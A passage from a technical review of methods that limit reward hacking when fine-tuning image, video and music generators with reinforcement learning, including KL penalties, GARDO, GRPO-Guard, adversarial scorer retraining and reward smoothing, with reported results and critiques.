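The third part of GARDO updates the anchor, the model that the penalty compares the generator with. Ordinarily the anchor is the original model throughout training. GARDO replaces it with a copy of the current generator whenever the KL loss exceeds a small threshold, or after 100 gradient steps at the latest, so that an outdated anchor doesn't hold back training.

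Refreshing the anchor removes any fixed limit on total drift. If every image is penalized and training reaches its optimum before each reset, each round multiplies an image's probability by a factor proportional to $e^{\tilde R/\beta}$. After $N$ rounds the distribution is proportional to $p_0(x)\,e^{N\tilde R(x)/\beta}$, which is the optimum for a penalty of only $\beta/N$. In the earlier example, five rounds at $\beta=0.5$ would raise the share of flawed images to 60%, and ten rounds to over 99%. GARDO probably resets its anchor well before reaching the optimum, but over a long run it has to rely on the gate to pick the right images to penalize.

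Finally, a diversity bonus favours good images that differ from the others in their group. GARDO computes DINOv3 embeddings $e_i$ and measures the distance from each image to its nearest neighbour:

$$d_i=\min_{j\neq i}\big(1-\cos(e_i,e_j)\big).$$

The formula multiplies an image's advantage by $d_i$ if the advantage is positive and leaves it unchanged otherwise, so a bad image gains nothing from being unusual. For example, an advantage of 1.2 becomes 0.12 if the image's nearest neighbour has a cosine similarity of 0.9, and 0.48 if the similarity is 0.6. As written, the formula therefore shrinks most positive advantages, and the "bonus" for unusual images is that their advantages shrink less.

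He and colleagues also tried the much simpler change of not dividing the advantages by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Tiny differences in score then produce tiny updates.

### GARDO on lettering and object counts

The main experiments used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with two rewards, one for lettering and one for GenEval's object counts, colours and positions. The lettering reward is 1 minus the number of character edits needed to correct the text, divided by its length, so "GARDA" in place of "GARDO" scores 0.8. These are the lettering results:

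| Version | Steps | Lettering (training score) | PickScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 0.58 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No penalty | 600 | 0.93 | 21.82 | 8.11 | 18.15 |
| No penalty, no division | 600 | 0.92 | 22.05 | 8.32 | 19.37 |
| Ordinary penalty ($\beta=0.01$), no division | 600 | 0.86 | 22.45 | 9.89 | 21.32 |
| GARDO without diversity bonus | 600 | 0.91 | 22.41 | 9.22 | 19.89 |
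| GARDO | 600 | 0.92 | 22.41 | 9.75 | 21.60 |

Without a penalty for moving away from the original model, training made the lettering accurate but produced noisy pictures with blurred backgrounds. The ordinary penalty kept the other scores from dropping, but lettering accuracy was 6 points lower than without it. GARDO got nearly the same accuracy as unpenalised training while keeping PickScore and HPSv3 at the original model's level.

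On GenEval, 2,000 training steps without a penalty raised the score from 0.63 to 0.95 but lowered HPSv3 to 6.73. Training with the ordinary penalty gave a GenEval score of 0.81 and an HPSv3 of 10.17. GARDO reached 0.95 on GenEval with an HPSv3 of 9.27, far above unpenalised training but slightly below the original model. It also reached 38% accuracy in the test with ten objects, higher than training without a penalty.

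He and colleagues count the aesthetic score and ImageReward among their unseen measures, but GARDO's gate uses both to select which images to penalise. PickScore and HPSv3 are better evidence because GARDO doesn't use them. The diversity figures come from DINOv3, which also supplies the bonus, so GARDO has an advantage there too.

### Whether the penalty prevents hacking or delays it

In 2024, *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* described early stopping and KL penalties as the usual safeguards but noted that statistical evidence for both was lacking. Its remedy, TDPO, gives each denoising step a separate reward. A small critic network predicts the final score from the partly denoised image, and the step's reward is the actual score minus that prediction. A second version, TDPO-R, also periodically resets the critic's most active neurons, because these seemed to overfit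 to early training while the dormant ones acted as a restraint. When Yan and colleagues later compared four methods at the same aesthetic score, TDPO preserved the least diversity.

*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Liang, Zhang and Yang, May 2026) concludes that a KL penalty mainly changes how long reward hacking takes to appear. Liang, Zhang and Yang agree that a penalty slows the rise in reward. But when their runs with and without one reached comparable rewards, the images showed similar signs of hacking, such as recurring styles or missing backgrounds. They give no figures for the comparison, so it is hard to tell how similar the runs were.

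This result is expected in theory if each update of unpenalised training multiplies every image's probability by $e^{\eta\tilde R}$, where $\eta$ is a small step size, and then rescales the probabilities. After $n$ updates, the generator's distribution is proportional to $p_0(x)\,e^{n\eta\tilde R(x)}$, which is exactly the penalised optimum for $\beta=1/(n\eta)$. Unpenalised training therefore passes through the same distributions that progressively weaker penalties would produce, so at an equal average score both methods give the same share of flawed images.

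Real training updates shared weights using small groups of samples, so it may stray from this path. Suppose the original model produces 89% ordinary images that score 0.5, 10% excellent images that score 0.9 and 1% flawed images that score 1.0. With $\beta=0.1$, the penalised optimum has 19% flawed images and an average score of 0.87. An unpenalised run that lost the excellent images along the way would need about 75% flawed images to reach that average. Here the penalty would reduce hacking even at the same average score.

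A strong penalty limits reward hacking as well as delaying it. In the two-image example, $\beta=0.5$ keeps the share of flawed images at 3% however long training lasts. But it also keeps the average score at 0.51, barely above where it started, so reaching a higher score requires a weaker penalty.

Studies that favour KL penalties mostly compare runs after the same number of steps, when the penalised run has a lower reward. In He and colleagues' GenEval experiment, for example, the run with the ordinary penalty looks much better on HPSv3, but its training score is 0.81 against 0.95. Shen and colleagues' versions with different penalties also ended at different levels of face similarity.

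A second experiment by He and colleagues is closer to a fair comparison, although they don't present it as one. They trained on GenEval with DiffusionNFT, an algorithm that adjusts the predicted velocity without computing probabilities, and ran the penalised version for longer.

| Version | Steps | GenEval (training score) | PickScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 0.63 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
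| KL penalty | 400 | 0.72 | 22.54 | 11.51 | 13.87 |
| KL penalty | 1,200 | 0.90 | 21.96 | 10.04 | 13.70 |
| No penalty | 400 | 0.94 | 21.85 | 5.66 | 11.78 |
| GARDO | 400 | 0.95 | 22.59 | 12.17 | 14.57 |

Between 400 and 1,200 steps, the penalised run's PickScore fell by 0.58 while its training score rose by 0.18. If these trends continued in a straight line until the training score reached 0.94, PickScore would be about 21.83, the same as without a penalty, which supports Liang and colleagues. HPSv3 would be about 9.7, far above the 5.66 reached without a penalty, which supports the other side. This extrapolation is crude, and there is only one run of each kind. Still, the penalty seems to have prevented some of the damage here and only delayed the rest. It did little to preserve diversity, which had already dropped sharply by step 400.

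The case for a selective penalty is stronger. On lettering, GARDO without the diversity bonus reached nearly the same training score as the unpenalised runs (0.91 against 0.92 and 0.93), and its HPSv3 was about a point higher. On GenEval, GARDO without the bonus and unpenalised training both scored 0.95, but their HPSv3 scores were 8.61 and 6.73 respectively. However, the gate uses information from two other scorers, so these results can't show what an ordinary KL penalty does.

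A fair test would compare several values of $\beta$, including zero, at matching scores.

### Stopping early

If a penalty only delays hacking, a developer could get the same generator with less computation by leaving out the penalty and stopping training sooner. In the DiffusionNFT experiment, the run with a penalty took three times as many steps as the run without one to reach a slightly lower score.

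Early stopping is also useful alongside other safeguards. Liang and colleagues found that training on several rewards made hacking milder and delayed it, but shortcuts could still take over in a long run, so they still recommend early stopping. In He and colleagues' lettering experiment, continuing GARDO from 600 to 1,400 steps raised accuracy from 0.92 to 0.96 but lowered the HPSv3 score from 9.75 to 9.51 and diversity from 21.60 to 21.03. These losses are small, and whether the gain in accuracy justifies them depends on what the images are for.

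A drawback of stopping training early is that one stopping point has to serve every prompt. By the time a generator has learned to spell long signs correctly, it may have started to spoil simple portraits. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) also warn in *GRPO-Guard* that stopping early can end training before the generator has learned all it could.

### Correcting the update ratio

*GRPO-Guard* repairs the clipping that GRPO methods apply to $w$, the ratio of a denoising decision's new probability to its old one. The upper limit, $1+\epsilon$, applies to good images, and the lower limit, $1-\epsilon$, applies to bad ones. Wang and colleagues found that in Flow-GRPO the upper limit did not take effect at any denoising step.

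The cause is the Gaussian from which each step draws the next image. Let $s_t$ be its standard deviation, $z$ the random noise and $\Delta\mu$ the old mean minus the new one. Then

$$\log w=-\frac{\|\Delta\mu\|^2}{2s_t^2}-\frac{\Delta\mu\cdot z}{s_t}.$$

The first term is always negative and the second averages zero, so the ratio usually falls below 1. How often this happens depends on $d=\|\Delta\mu\|/s_t$, the size of the shift relative to the noise. The share of ratios above 1 is 46% at $d=0.2$, 16% at $d=2$, and about 0.1% at $d=6$. An image has so many values that invisible changes to each can add up to a large $d$.

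Wang and colleagues describe this as a mean ratio below 1. In exact arithmetic, a few very large ratios would bring the mean back to 1, but the typical ratio would still be too low. As a result, clipping limits updates that make low-scoring images less likely, but not those that make high-scoring images more likely.

Their correction adds the missing term back and removes the dependence on the noise level:

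$$\log\hat w=s_t\left(\log w+\frac{\|\Delta\mu\|^2}{2s_t^2}\right)=-\Delta\mu\cdot z .$$

The corrected value is as likely to be positive as negative, so both limits work. Wang and colleagues also divide each step's loss by the length of the step, because in Flow-GRPO the gradients at some steps were about 20 times as large as those at others. Their changes reduced that factor to about 2.5.

The results are at almost equal training scores, which makes them more useful evidence than most. The last column averages HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward, with the original model set to 1.

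| Generator and reward | Method | Training score | Held-out average |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD 3.5 Medium, GenEval | Flow-GRPO | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| | GRPO-Guard | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| SD 3.5 Medium, lettering | Flow-GRPO | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| | GRPO-Guard | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| SD 3.5 Medium, PickScore | Flow-GRPO | 23.1 | 1.16 |
| | GRPO-Guard | 23.3 | 1.20 |
| FLUX.1-dev, GenEval | DanceGRPO | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| | GRPO-Guard | 0.81 | 1.02 |
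| FLUX.1-dev, lettering | DanceGRPO | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| | GRPO-Guard | 0.89 | 1.02 |

GRPO-Guard did better in all five pairs, though on the first it still ended 11% below the original model. People compared 100 pairs of images for GenEval and 100 for lettering, and clearly preferred GRPO-Guard's images to those of the uncorrected methods. Wang and colleagues also lowered the learning rate, which may account for some of the gain.

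The PickScore rows show that held-out scorers can fail to detect major flaws. Flow-GRPO's average rose to 1.16, even though its faces became nearly identical across random seeds and its body proportions were distorted. GRPO-Guard's sample images have more varied faces and more realistic bodies.

The supplement to *GRPO-Guard* also tests a KL penalty on the lettering task. The penalty slowed Flow-GRPO considerably. With the same penalty, GRPO-Guard learned faster than Flow-GRPO and kept a higher held-out score, so the two safeguards can work together. The supplement shows these results as training curves, without exact figures.

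Wang and colleagues acknowledge that correcting the ratio can't fix flaws in the scorer. If the scorer gives a flawed image the highest score, balanced updates still move the generator towards producing it.

### Using the original model for the early steps

A KL penalty usually keeps every denoising step close to the original model. *ImageReFL* (Sorokin, Nakhodnov and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the original model for the early steps and a fine-tuned one to finish the image. This amounts to an infinitely strong penalty on the early steps and none on the late ones. The early steps determine composition and pose, so these should stay as varied as they were before fine-tuning.

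Sorokin and colleagues first tried switching partway through sampling from the original model to one fine-tuned with ordinary ReFL, which had begun to repeat similar faces and background spots of light. The switch restored much of the variety, but on Stable Diffusion 1.5 the fine-tuned model had to handle 30 of the 40 steps to give good quality. Although ReFL passes the gradient through only one late step, the fine-tuned model generates the whole image during training, so it can learn to make early steps that lead to a high score.

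In most training updates, ImageReFL adds noise to a real image, has the model remove it, and passes the scorer's gradient back through the final step. The model therefore learns to improve a picture whose layout already exists. A second loss term keeps training the model on the original denoising task. Every fourth update is an ordinary ReFL update, which limits overfitting to the late steps. The tuned model is then needed only for the last 10 steps on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the last 5 on SDXL.

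These results are from training on HPSv2.1. The first two methods use the same ReFL-trained weights. Diversity is the average DINO distance between images for the same prompt.

| Generator | Method | HPSv2.1 (training score) | PickScore | ImageReward | Diversity | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5 | ReFL | 37.80 | 22.07 | 1.163 | 0.172 | 48.4 |
| SD 1.5 | ReFL, original model first | 36.83 | 22.00 | 1.070 | 0.220 | 39.8 |
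| SD 1.5 | ImageReFL | 37.00 | 22.05 | 1.178 | 0.220 | 39.9 |
| SDXL | ReFL | 39.31 | 22.96 | 1.475 | 0.153 | 45.3 |
| SDXL | ReFL, original model first | 37.02 | 23.25 | 1.445 | 0.232 | 29.0 |
| SDXL | ImageReFL | 37.00 | 23.54 | 1.519 | 0.212 | 31.7 |

Most of the gain in diversity comes from the handover, which needs no new training. ImageReFL's training mainly raises the other quality scores, while HPSv2.1 stays about the same. Plain ReFL has a higher training score than either, so its lower diversity could be partly due to more optimisation.

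In a study, 20 people cast 4,800 votes on rows of images for the same prompt, a layout that makes a loss of variety easy to notice. ImageReFL beat ReFL on diversity in 69% to 77% of comparisons, depending on the generator and scorer. It also won on visual appeal in three of four settings. In the fourth, Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained against HPSv2.1, it lost narrowly with 46%.

The method requires two sets of weights, which is a burden with large models, and an inaccurate scorer can still introduce artefacts in the late steps. It probably wouldn't prevent stiff small faces either. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned only the network their video generator uses for the cleaner steps, and without a KL penalty the generator still produced such faces.

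## Rewards that are harder to exploit

A KL penalty makes the scorer's mistakes harder to exploit but doesn't correct them. The alternative is to change the reward so that it contains fewer mistakes. Researchers have combined several scorers, retrained the scorer while the generator learns, made the scorer less sensitive to small changes, and replaced the single score with written rules.

### Several scorers at once

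When a generator is trained against several scorers instead of one, a flaw would ideally have to raise all their scores to be rewarded, which is much harder if the scorers make different mistakes. Suppose that each of three scorers overrates 10% of the flaws a generator could pick up. If their errors are independent, all three overrate only 0.1% of the flaws. But if they inherited the same errors from CLIP, all three overrate the same 10%.

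Most developers add the scores together, which is a weaker safeguard because a gain on one score can outweigh a loss on another. A scorer that doesn't react to a flaw can't protect against it, which is why adding Grounding DINO to HPS did not fix Janus-Pro's over-saturated colours.

The weights are also hard to choose. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, trained Stable Diffusion 3 on a combination of PickScore and lettering accuracy. Lettering accuracy reached 0.91, as high as when it was the only reward. Training on PickScore alone had raised PickScore from the original model's 21.70 to 22.82, but with the combined reward it fell slightly to 21.60, apparently because the lettering reward outweighed it.

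Adding scorers helps mainly when the reward leaves out qualities that matter, because each scorer can measure something the others don't. It reduces scorer error only if two scorers measure the same quantity and make different errors.

### A separate target for each prompt

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, object to the fixed weighted sum for another reason. The highest score that a good image can reach differs from prompt to prompt, but existing methods minimise the same loss for all of them:

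$$\mathcal L(x)=C-\sum_k w_k R_k(x).$$

They blame hacking on the constant $C$, which sets one upper bound for every prompt. As written, though, $C$ has no effect on the gradient, so its value can't cause hacking. A better objection is that this loss keeps pushing scores up even when a prompt's images are already as good as they can sensibly get.

Training on one scorer can also lower the scores from others. When Ba and colleagues trained on CLIP similarity alone for 400 steps, CLIP rose by 7.3% and ICT, another score for agreement with the prompt, rose by 6.2%, but two preference scores, HPS and HP, fell by 2.8% and 4.4%.

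One method gives each prompt its own target. The generator makes a set of candidate images, and every scorer rates them. One image dominates another if it scores at least as high with every scorer and higher with at least one. The candidates that no other candidate dominates form the Pareto frontier, and their scores are the target.

In an invented example, two scorers rate the images for one prompt, and the frontier consists of two images that score (0.9, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.9). During training, the generator produces two weaker images. Optimal transport matches these to the frontier images so that the total squared distance between matched scores is as small as possible.

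| Weaker image | Cost to reach (0.9, 0.6) | Cost to reach (0.6, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.3) | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| (0.3, 0.5) | 0.37 | 0.25 |

The plan with the lowest transport cost sends each image to the target that has the same strength as the image. Training then lowers that cost by passing its gradient back through the scorers, as DRaFT does. A weighted sum would reward both images for the same mixture of gains, whatever their strengths. The transport cost also falls to zero at the target, so pushing an image's scores any further would not lower it.

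This fixed frontier is meant for scorers that collapse easily. Ba and colleagues sort scorers by how often they predict people's choices, from 60% of the time for CLIP to 88% for HP. During training, GPT-4o checks for early signs of collapse. When it finds them, the system drops the weak scorer responsible and returns to an earlier saved version. The remaining strong scorers then use a moving frontier, in which the best images in the current batch serve as targets for the rest.

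The joint domination rate is the share of images that improve on a baseline under every scorer at once. It is stricter than an average because a large gain on one score cannot offset a loss on another. The rate was 48.0% with two scorers and 17.1% with four, so most images still failed to improve on at least one of the four scores. These results are reported as gains of 11% and 3.4% over strong existing methods. People preferred the method's images in nearly 80% of comparisons.

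These measures don't correct errors that all the scorers share. The procedure builds the frontier from scores alone, so a garish candidate that every scorer overrates becomes a target. The fixed frontier limits the damage to flaws that the generator already produces, while the moving frontier can drift towards new flaws.

### Retraining the scorer against reference images

If the scorer stays fixed, its weaknesses do too, and a long training run gives the generator more chances to exploit them. Mao and colleagues therefore keep correcting the scorer during training. Their method, Adv-GRPO, borrows from generative adversarial networks, in which a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell real examples from generated ones while the generator learns to produce examples that pass as real.

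They first applied it to PickScore. For each prompt, a newer generator, Qwen-Image, supplied eight reference images, meaning here examples of good output and not photos of a particular person. Training proceeds as in Flow-GRPO until the average score of the generated images exceeds that of the references. Mao and colleagues treat this as a sign of possible hacking, and respond by retraining the last two layers of PickScore's image encoder to minimise

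$$-\mathbb E\big[\log R(x_{\text{ref}})\big]-\mathbb E\big[\log(1-R(x_{\text{gen}}))\big].$$

This raises the scores of the references and lowers those of the generated images. If the generator has been gaining reward from exaggerated colour that the references lack, that colour should now earn less reward.

Twelve experts compared images from Mao and colleagues' version with images from Flow-GRPO on 100 prompts. When PickScore was the reward, they preferred the new version's image quality in 70.0% of comparisons. The two versions had almost equal PickScores, 22.78 and 22.82, so the gain did not come from stopping training earlier. The retrained scorer was harder to exploit, but training still did some damage, since the new version beat the original model on aesthetics in 72.6% of comparisons but lost to it on image quality.

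The version trained on lettering beat Flow-GRPO by more, with a win rate of 85.3% for aesthetics, but that experiment did not use a retrained scorer. A program checks the lettering, and a discriminator's training cannot change a program. Mao and colleagues instead added a second, fixed reward for CLIP similarity to a reference image:

$$R=\lambda R_{\text{lettering}}+(1-\lambda)\,\text{sim}_{\text{CLIP}}(x_{\text{gen}},x_{\text{ref}}).$$

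Both versions spelled equally well, with an accuracy of 0.91. This is strong evidence that lettering was an incomplete target and that a second reward can supply much of what it missed, but it isn't evidence for adversarial training.

Flow-GRPO also had no access to the Qwen-Image pictures, so some of the advantage over it in both experiments may come from imitating a stronger generator. The supplement reports that the generated images outscored the references throughout training. The paper treats this as a warning of hacking, so either the retraining never caught up or the warning is unreliable.

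### DINO features as the reward

PickScore's biases survive some retraining, so Mao and colleagues also tried a reward with no preference data in it. They froze DINOv2, attached a small classifier $h$ to its features, and trained only the classifier to separate references from generated images. It judges the whole image through one summary vector $f_{\text{image}}$ and local detail through a random set $S$ of patches:

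$$R(x)=0.7\,h(f_{\text{image}})+0.3\,\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j\in S}h(f_j).$$

Experts preferred this version to the original Stable Diffusion 3 on aesthetics, quality and agreement with the prompt, with a 72.4% win rate for aesthetics. Training with PickScore, by contrast, made at least one of the three worse. This version also won over 70% of comparisons on both aesthetics and quality against a generator trained directly on the reference images from Qwen-Image, so those images do not explain the whole gain.

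This broad reward raised lettering accuracy from 0.59 to 0.69, compared with 0.91 for a reward dedicated to lettering.

A discriminator of this kind rewards any feature that distinguishes the references from the generator's output, whether or not it relates to quality. When Mao and colleagues used anime pictures as references, the generator's images took on an anime style. The generator would likewise pick up Qwen-Image's habits, including any faults, from references made with that model. Because the reference set now plays the role of the score, a developer has to choose it as carefully as a scorer.

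### Why a moving scorer can protect variety

Retraining a scorer can also fix something that no fixed scorer of single images can, the loss of diversity. Suppose the discriminator sees equal numbers of real and generated examples and learns to separate them as well as possible. For an output $x$ that makes up a share $p_{\text{real}}(x)$ of the real data and $p(x)$ of the generator's output, it then gives the probability

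$$D(x)=\frac{p_{\text{real}}(x)}{p_{\text{real}}(x)+p(x)}$$

that $x$ is real. A common way to turn this into a reward is $-\log(1-D(x))$. If a pattern makes up 2% of the real data but 40% of the output, $D$ is 0.048 and the reward is only 0.05. If the generator produces the same pattern just 0.5% of the time, $D$ is 0.8 and the reward is 1.61. Overused outputs lose their value even if each one is flawless.

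In *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) trained a model to play chords under a live melody without knowing which notes come next. Their main reward came from learned models that scored how well the chords fit the melody. Training on it made the model repeat a few safe chords, a form of mode collapse. They then added a discriminator that compares the model's chord sequences with those in a collection of pop and folk songs.

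| Version | Notes that belong to the current chord | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the songs only | 0.368 | 29.5 |
| Reward training without discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 |
| Reward training with discriminator | 0.497 | 26.6 |
| Chords in the original songs | 0.727 | 27.9 |

The diversity figure estimates the number of distinct patterns. Adding the discriminator restored most of the lost variety without making the chords fit less well. The second and third rows differ only in the discriminator. Both include a KL penalty, which alone evidently did not prevent the collapse. The effect held across three training runs and with a version of GRPO, where diversity rose from 16.9 to 26.6.

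Twelve experienced musicians then played with the system. They rated its speed of adaptation and their own sense of control significantly higher than with an earlier system that had no discriminator. One complained that the earlier system kept repeating the same two chords.

### What a discriminator costs

The reward changes whenever the discriminator learns, so the generator has no fixed objective. A discriminator that learns too fast also stops being useful, because once it scores every output near zero, the rewards differ too little to guide the generator's training. In GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation would then amplify whatever random differences remain.

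Wu and colleagues control this by limiting how often they update the discriminator. For the first 200 steps, they update it once for every five updates of the music model. After that, they update it only if the average reward from the discriminator over the last three steps exceeds 1.0 (a $D$ of about 0.63), a sign that the model has begun to fool it. The discriminator received only 67 updates over the 1,000-step run.

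Doubling the weight of the new reward reduced the share of notes that fit the chord from 0.497 to 0.456 without increasing diversity. A discriminator given both the melody and the chords did worse, with a diversity of 23.5, than one given only the chords. Wu and colleagues suspect that the discriminator given both memorised particular songs.

The system still needs simpler safeguards alongside the discriminator. It includes hand-written penalties for long silences, repeated chords, stopping early and malformed output. When Wu and colleagues removed all four but kept the discriminator, the model exploited the remaining rewards by producing invalid chord sequences. Restoring only the penalty for malformed output fixed most of the problem.

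The reward is also biased towards the collection of pop and folk songs. It is highest when chords are as common in the output as in those songs, so it would probably suit a jazz pianist less well.

A discriminator given only the finished image is unlikely to reject a face copied from the reference image, because the copy looks real. To catch the copy, it would also need the reference image and the prompt, but adding these inputs could lead to the kind of memorisation that Wu and colleagues suspected.

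### Updating a scorer of restored faces

Face restoration turns a blurred or damaged photo of a face into a sharp one. It suits a scorer that is updated during training because developers make the training data by damaging good photos, so they always have the original as the right answer. In *DiffusionReward*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) first fine-tuned HPSv2 on 117,540 pairs of face images. In every pair that included the undamaged photo, they labelled that photo as the better one. For the remaining pairs, people labelled a subset, and a simple classifier trained on their answers labelled the others. On 360 new pairs, the resulting scorer agreed with people 87.8% of the time, compared with 63.1% for HPSv2.

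Even this specialised scorer was hackable. When training went wrong, some restored faces took on a uniform, almost painted look, and others had repeated blemishes that resembled acne. Wu and colleagues therefore update the scorer after every 10 updates of the restoration model. They pair its latest outputs with the undamaged photos and apply the Bradley-Terry loss, always with the photo as the winner:

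$$\mathcal L=-\log\sigma\big(r(x_{\text{photo}})-r(x_{\text{restored}})\big).$$

Each pair shows the same person in the same pose and lighting, so the scorer can learn little from it except the artifacts that restoration leaves. By contrast, Mao and colleagues' references share only a prompt with the generated images.

The experiment used two existing restoration models, DiffBIR and OSEDiff. MUSIQ, an image quality predictor, was one of six measures that the classifier used to label pairs for the scorer, so it is not a fully independent check even though it was not itself a reward.

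| Version | DiffBIR, MUSIQ | DiffBIR, aesthetic score | OSEDiff, MUSIQ | OSEDiff, aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74.46 | 5.794 | 73.41 | 5.772 |
| Fixed scorer | 71.12 | 5.606 | 69.97 | 5.891 |
| Updated scorer | 74.82 | 5.848 | 75.24 | 5.953 |

With a fixed scorer, MUSIQ scores fell below the original model's in both cases, but they rose above it and the acne-like marks disappeared when the scorer was updated. All the trained versions had penalties for drifting from the original weights and from the photo's structure, so the table isolates the effect of updating the scorer fairly well. The gain over the original DiffBIR is small, and there was no human comparison of the final results.

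The updates correct the scorer's errors in judging how good a face looks, but they do little for identity. A measure of facial likeness based on landmarks such as the eyes and mouth hardly changed when Wu and colleagues switched on the updates, and most of its earlier improvement came from the structural penalties. The method also has no obvious equivalent for a request such as "this person laughing on a beach", because no photo of that scene exists to serve as the winner.

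### Smoothing the scorer

If a generator raises its score through tiny patterns that have no visible meaning, the score should be fragile, and a slight disturbance would spoil the effect. A real improvement, such as a better-shaped hand, should survive the same disturbance. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* turns this into a training method, RSA-FT, which leaves the scorer's weights alone and replaces each score with the lowest one nearby:

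$$\tilde r(x)=\min_{\|\delta\|<\rho} r(x+\delta)\approx r\!\left(x-\rho\,\frac{g}{\|g\|}\right)\approx r(x)-\rho\,\|g\|.$$

Here $g$ is the scorer's gradient with respect to the image, and $\rho$ is the size of the disturbance. The method moves the image a small step in the direction that lowers the score fastest, then uses the gradient at that point. As an invented example, suppose $\rho$ is 0.01, one image scores 0.95 with a slope of 35, and another scores 0.80 with a slope of 1. Subtracting $\rho$ times the slope gives smoothed scores of 0.60 and 0.79, so training now favours the second image.

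RSA-FT also disturbs the generator's weights in the direction that lowers the score most, generates an image with them, and applies the resulting gradient to the original weights. This favours generators whose score doesn't depend on exact weight values. The paper reports that each disturbance helps on its own and that using both works best.

To test the idea behind the method, the researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 and recorded how sharply the score fell around the generated images. Sharpness correlated at −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward, neither of which was used in training. But all the measurements come from one training run, so sharpness may have risen and quality fallen only because both change as training goes on.

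The results of the method itself are better evidence. These are for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the HPSv2 test prompts:

| Method | HPSv2.1 (training score) | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 | 20.21 | 0.032 |
| AlignProp with RSA-FT | 32.02 | 21.53 | 0.528 |
| DRaFT-LV | 26.87 | 20.67 | 0.126 |
| DRaFT-LV with RSA-FT | 28.28 | 20.91 | 0.191 |
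| ReFL | 34.95 | 21.96 | 0.794 |
| ReFL with RSA-FT | 35.81 | 22.13 | 0.903 |

The held-out scores rose along with the training score, so less optimisation can't explain the gains. The gain for AlignProp is so large that smoothing probably improved the training itself, as well as preventing hacking. The benefit was slight on the stronger Stable Diffusion 3, where ReFL had lowered PickScore from 22.40 to 22.37 and smoothing brought it to 22.41. In a study with 17 people, images made with RSA-FT won 57% to 65% of comparisons on looks and 57% to 68% on agreement with the prompt. The researchers consider this study too small to be conclusive.

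The disturbance to the image is also extremely small. If $\rho=0.01$ is the length of the whole change, as the formula implies, each value in a 512 by 512 image changes by about 0.00001, a tiny fraction of one brightness level. It can therefore remove only very narrow peaks in the reward. The disturbance to the weights can alter the picture more broadly.

Smoothing addresses one kind of scorer error, the kind that resembles an adversarial attack. It gives direct reward backpropagation some of the protection that policy-gradient training gets from averaging over random noise. But smoothing may well leave an over-saturated image with a high score, because the image is still over-saturated after a tiny change. The same is true of a copied face, because it really is similar to the reference image.

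### Written rules and human judgements of identity

A single score gives no reason for its verdict, which makes its mistakes hard to find. AutoRubric-T2I, from Kao and colleagues, replaces it with a weighted list of rules in plain language. A vision-language model checks an image $x$ against each rule, and its probability of answering "yes" becomes that rule's score $s_j(x,c)$. The reward is

$$R(x,c)=\sum_j w_j\,s_j(x,c).$$

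To find the rules, a vision-language model studies 256 pairs of images in which people have chosen one, explains each choice, and turns the explanation into a rule that could apply to other images. Logistic regression then chooses the weights. If $\Delta_{ij}$ is the difference between the two images of pair $i$ under rule $j$, and $z_i$ is 1 or −1 depending on which image people chose, it minimises

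$$\lambda\sum_j|w_j|-\sum_i\log\sigma\Big(z_i\sum_j w_j\Delta_{ij}\Big).$$

The first term penalizes every weight and sets those of redundant rules to exactly zero, which keeps the list short. The second term is the Bradley-Terry loss. The procedure then collects the pairs that the current rules get wrong, uses the model to identify what they missed, adds new rules and refits the weights. Early rounds focus on pairs where the rules were wrong with high confidence, and later rounds on pairs where both images scored high. The procedure drops any pair that has come up more than four times, since its label may be noise.

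In Kao and colleagues' test with the chef's hat behind a snowball, the generator trained on HPSv3 added a person, while the one trained on the rules kept the requested objects in their places. The individual scores also helped locate the failure, because the HPSv3 generator's image scored high on visual quality but low on structure and the details of the prompt. Kao and colleagues report that Flow-GRPO training on the rules beat training on single-score reward models on two benchmarks, TIIF and UniGenBench++.

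A developer who notices that no rule covers expression can add one, making the target more complete. Scoring errors now come from the judge, which may answer "yes" to a rule that the image breaks. ArtifactReward, which works similarly but uses a single question about defects, also makes such mistakes. High marks on some rules can also offset a failure on another, and because the same list is used for every prompt, it may miss a requirement that matters for only a few.

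Vision-language models are weak at telling individuals apart, so having one check a rule such as "the person looks like the one in the photo" would be a poor substitute for a face recogniser. The video generator DreamVideo-Omni instead uses an identity reward trained on human judgements. Such a reward could correct the incomplete target that leads to copied faces, but only if the judgements cover what that target leaves out. People asked only whether two faces belong to the same person will accept a frozen copy, as ArcFace does. They would also need to see the prompt and choose between a copy and a good likeness with the requested expression.

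## Contrastive training objectives

A contrastive objective is a loss that rewards an output for being closer to a correct example than to incorrect ones, called negatives. Its effect depends on the negatives. If they are photos of strangers, the loss doesn't penalise a frozen copy of someone's face, because the copy is far from all of them. The same loss would penalise copying if the negatives were frozen copies.

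Researchers use the word "contrastive" for three different comparisons. Some methods compare the generated face with photos of the right person and of other people. Others run the generator with and without the input that specifies whose face to show, and compare the results. In a third group, a scorer ranks several outputs, and training moves the generator towards the high-ranked ones and away from the low-ranked ones.

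### The softmax contrastive loss

Let $s$ be the cosine similarity between the generated face and the correct example, and $s_1,\dots,s_N$ its similarities to $N$ negatives. The softmax contrastive loss, also known as InfoNCE, is

$$\mathcal L=-\log p,\qquad p=\frac{e^{s/\tau}}{e^{s/\tau}+\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_j/\tau}} .$$

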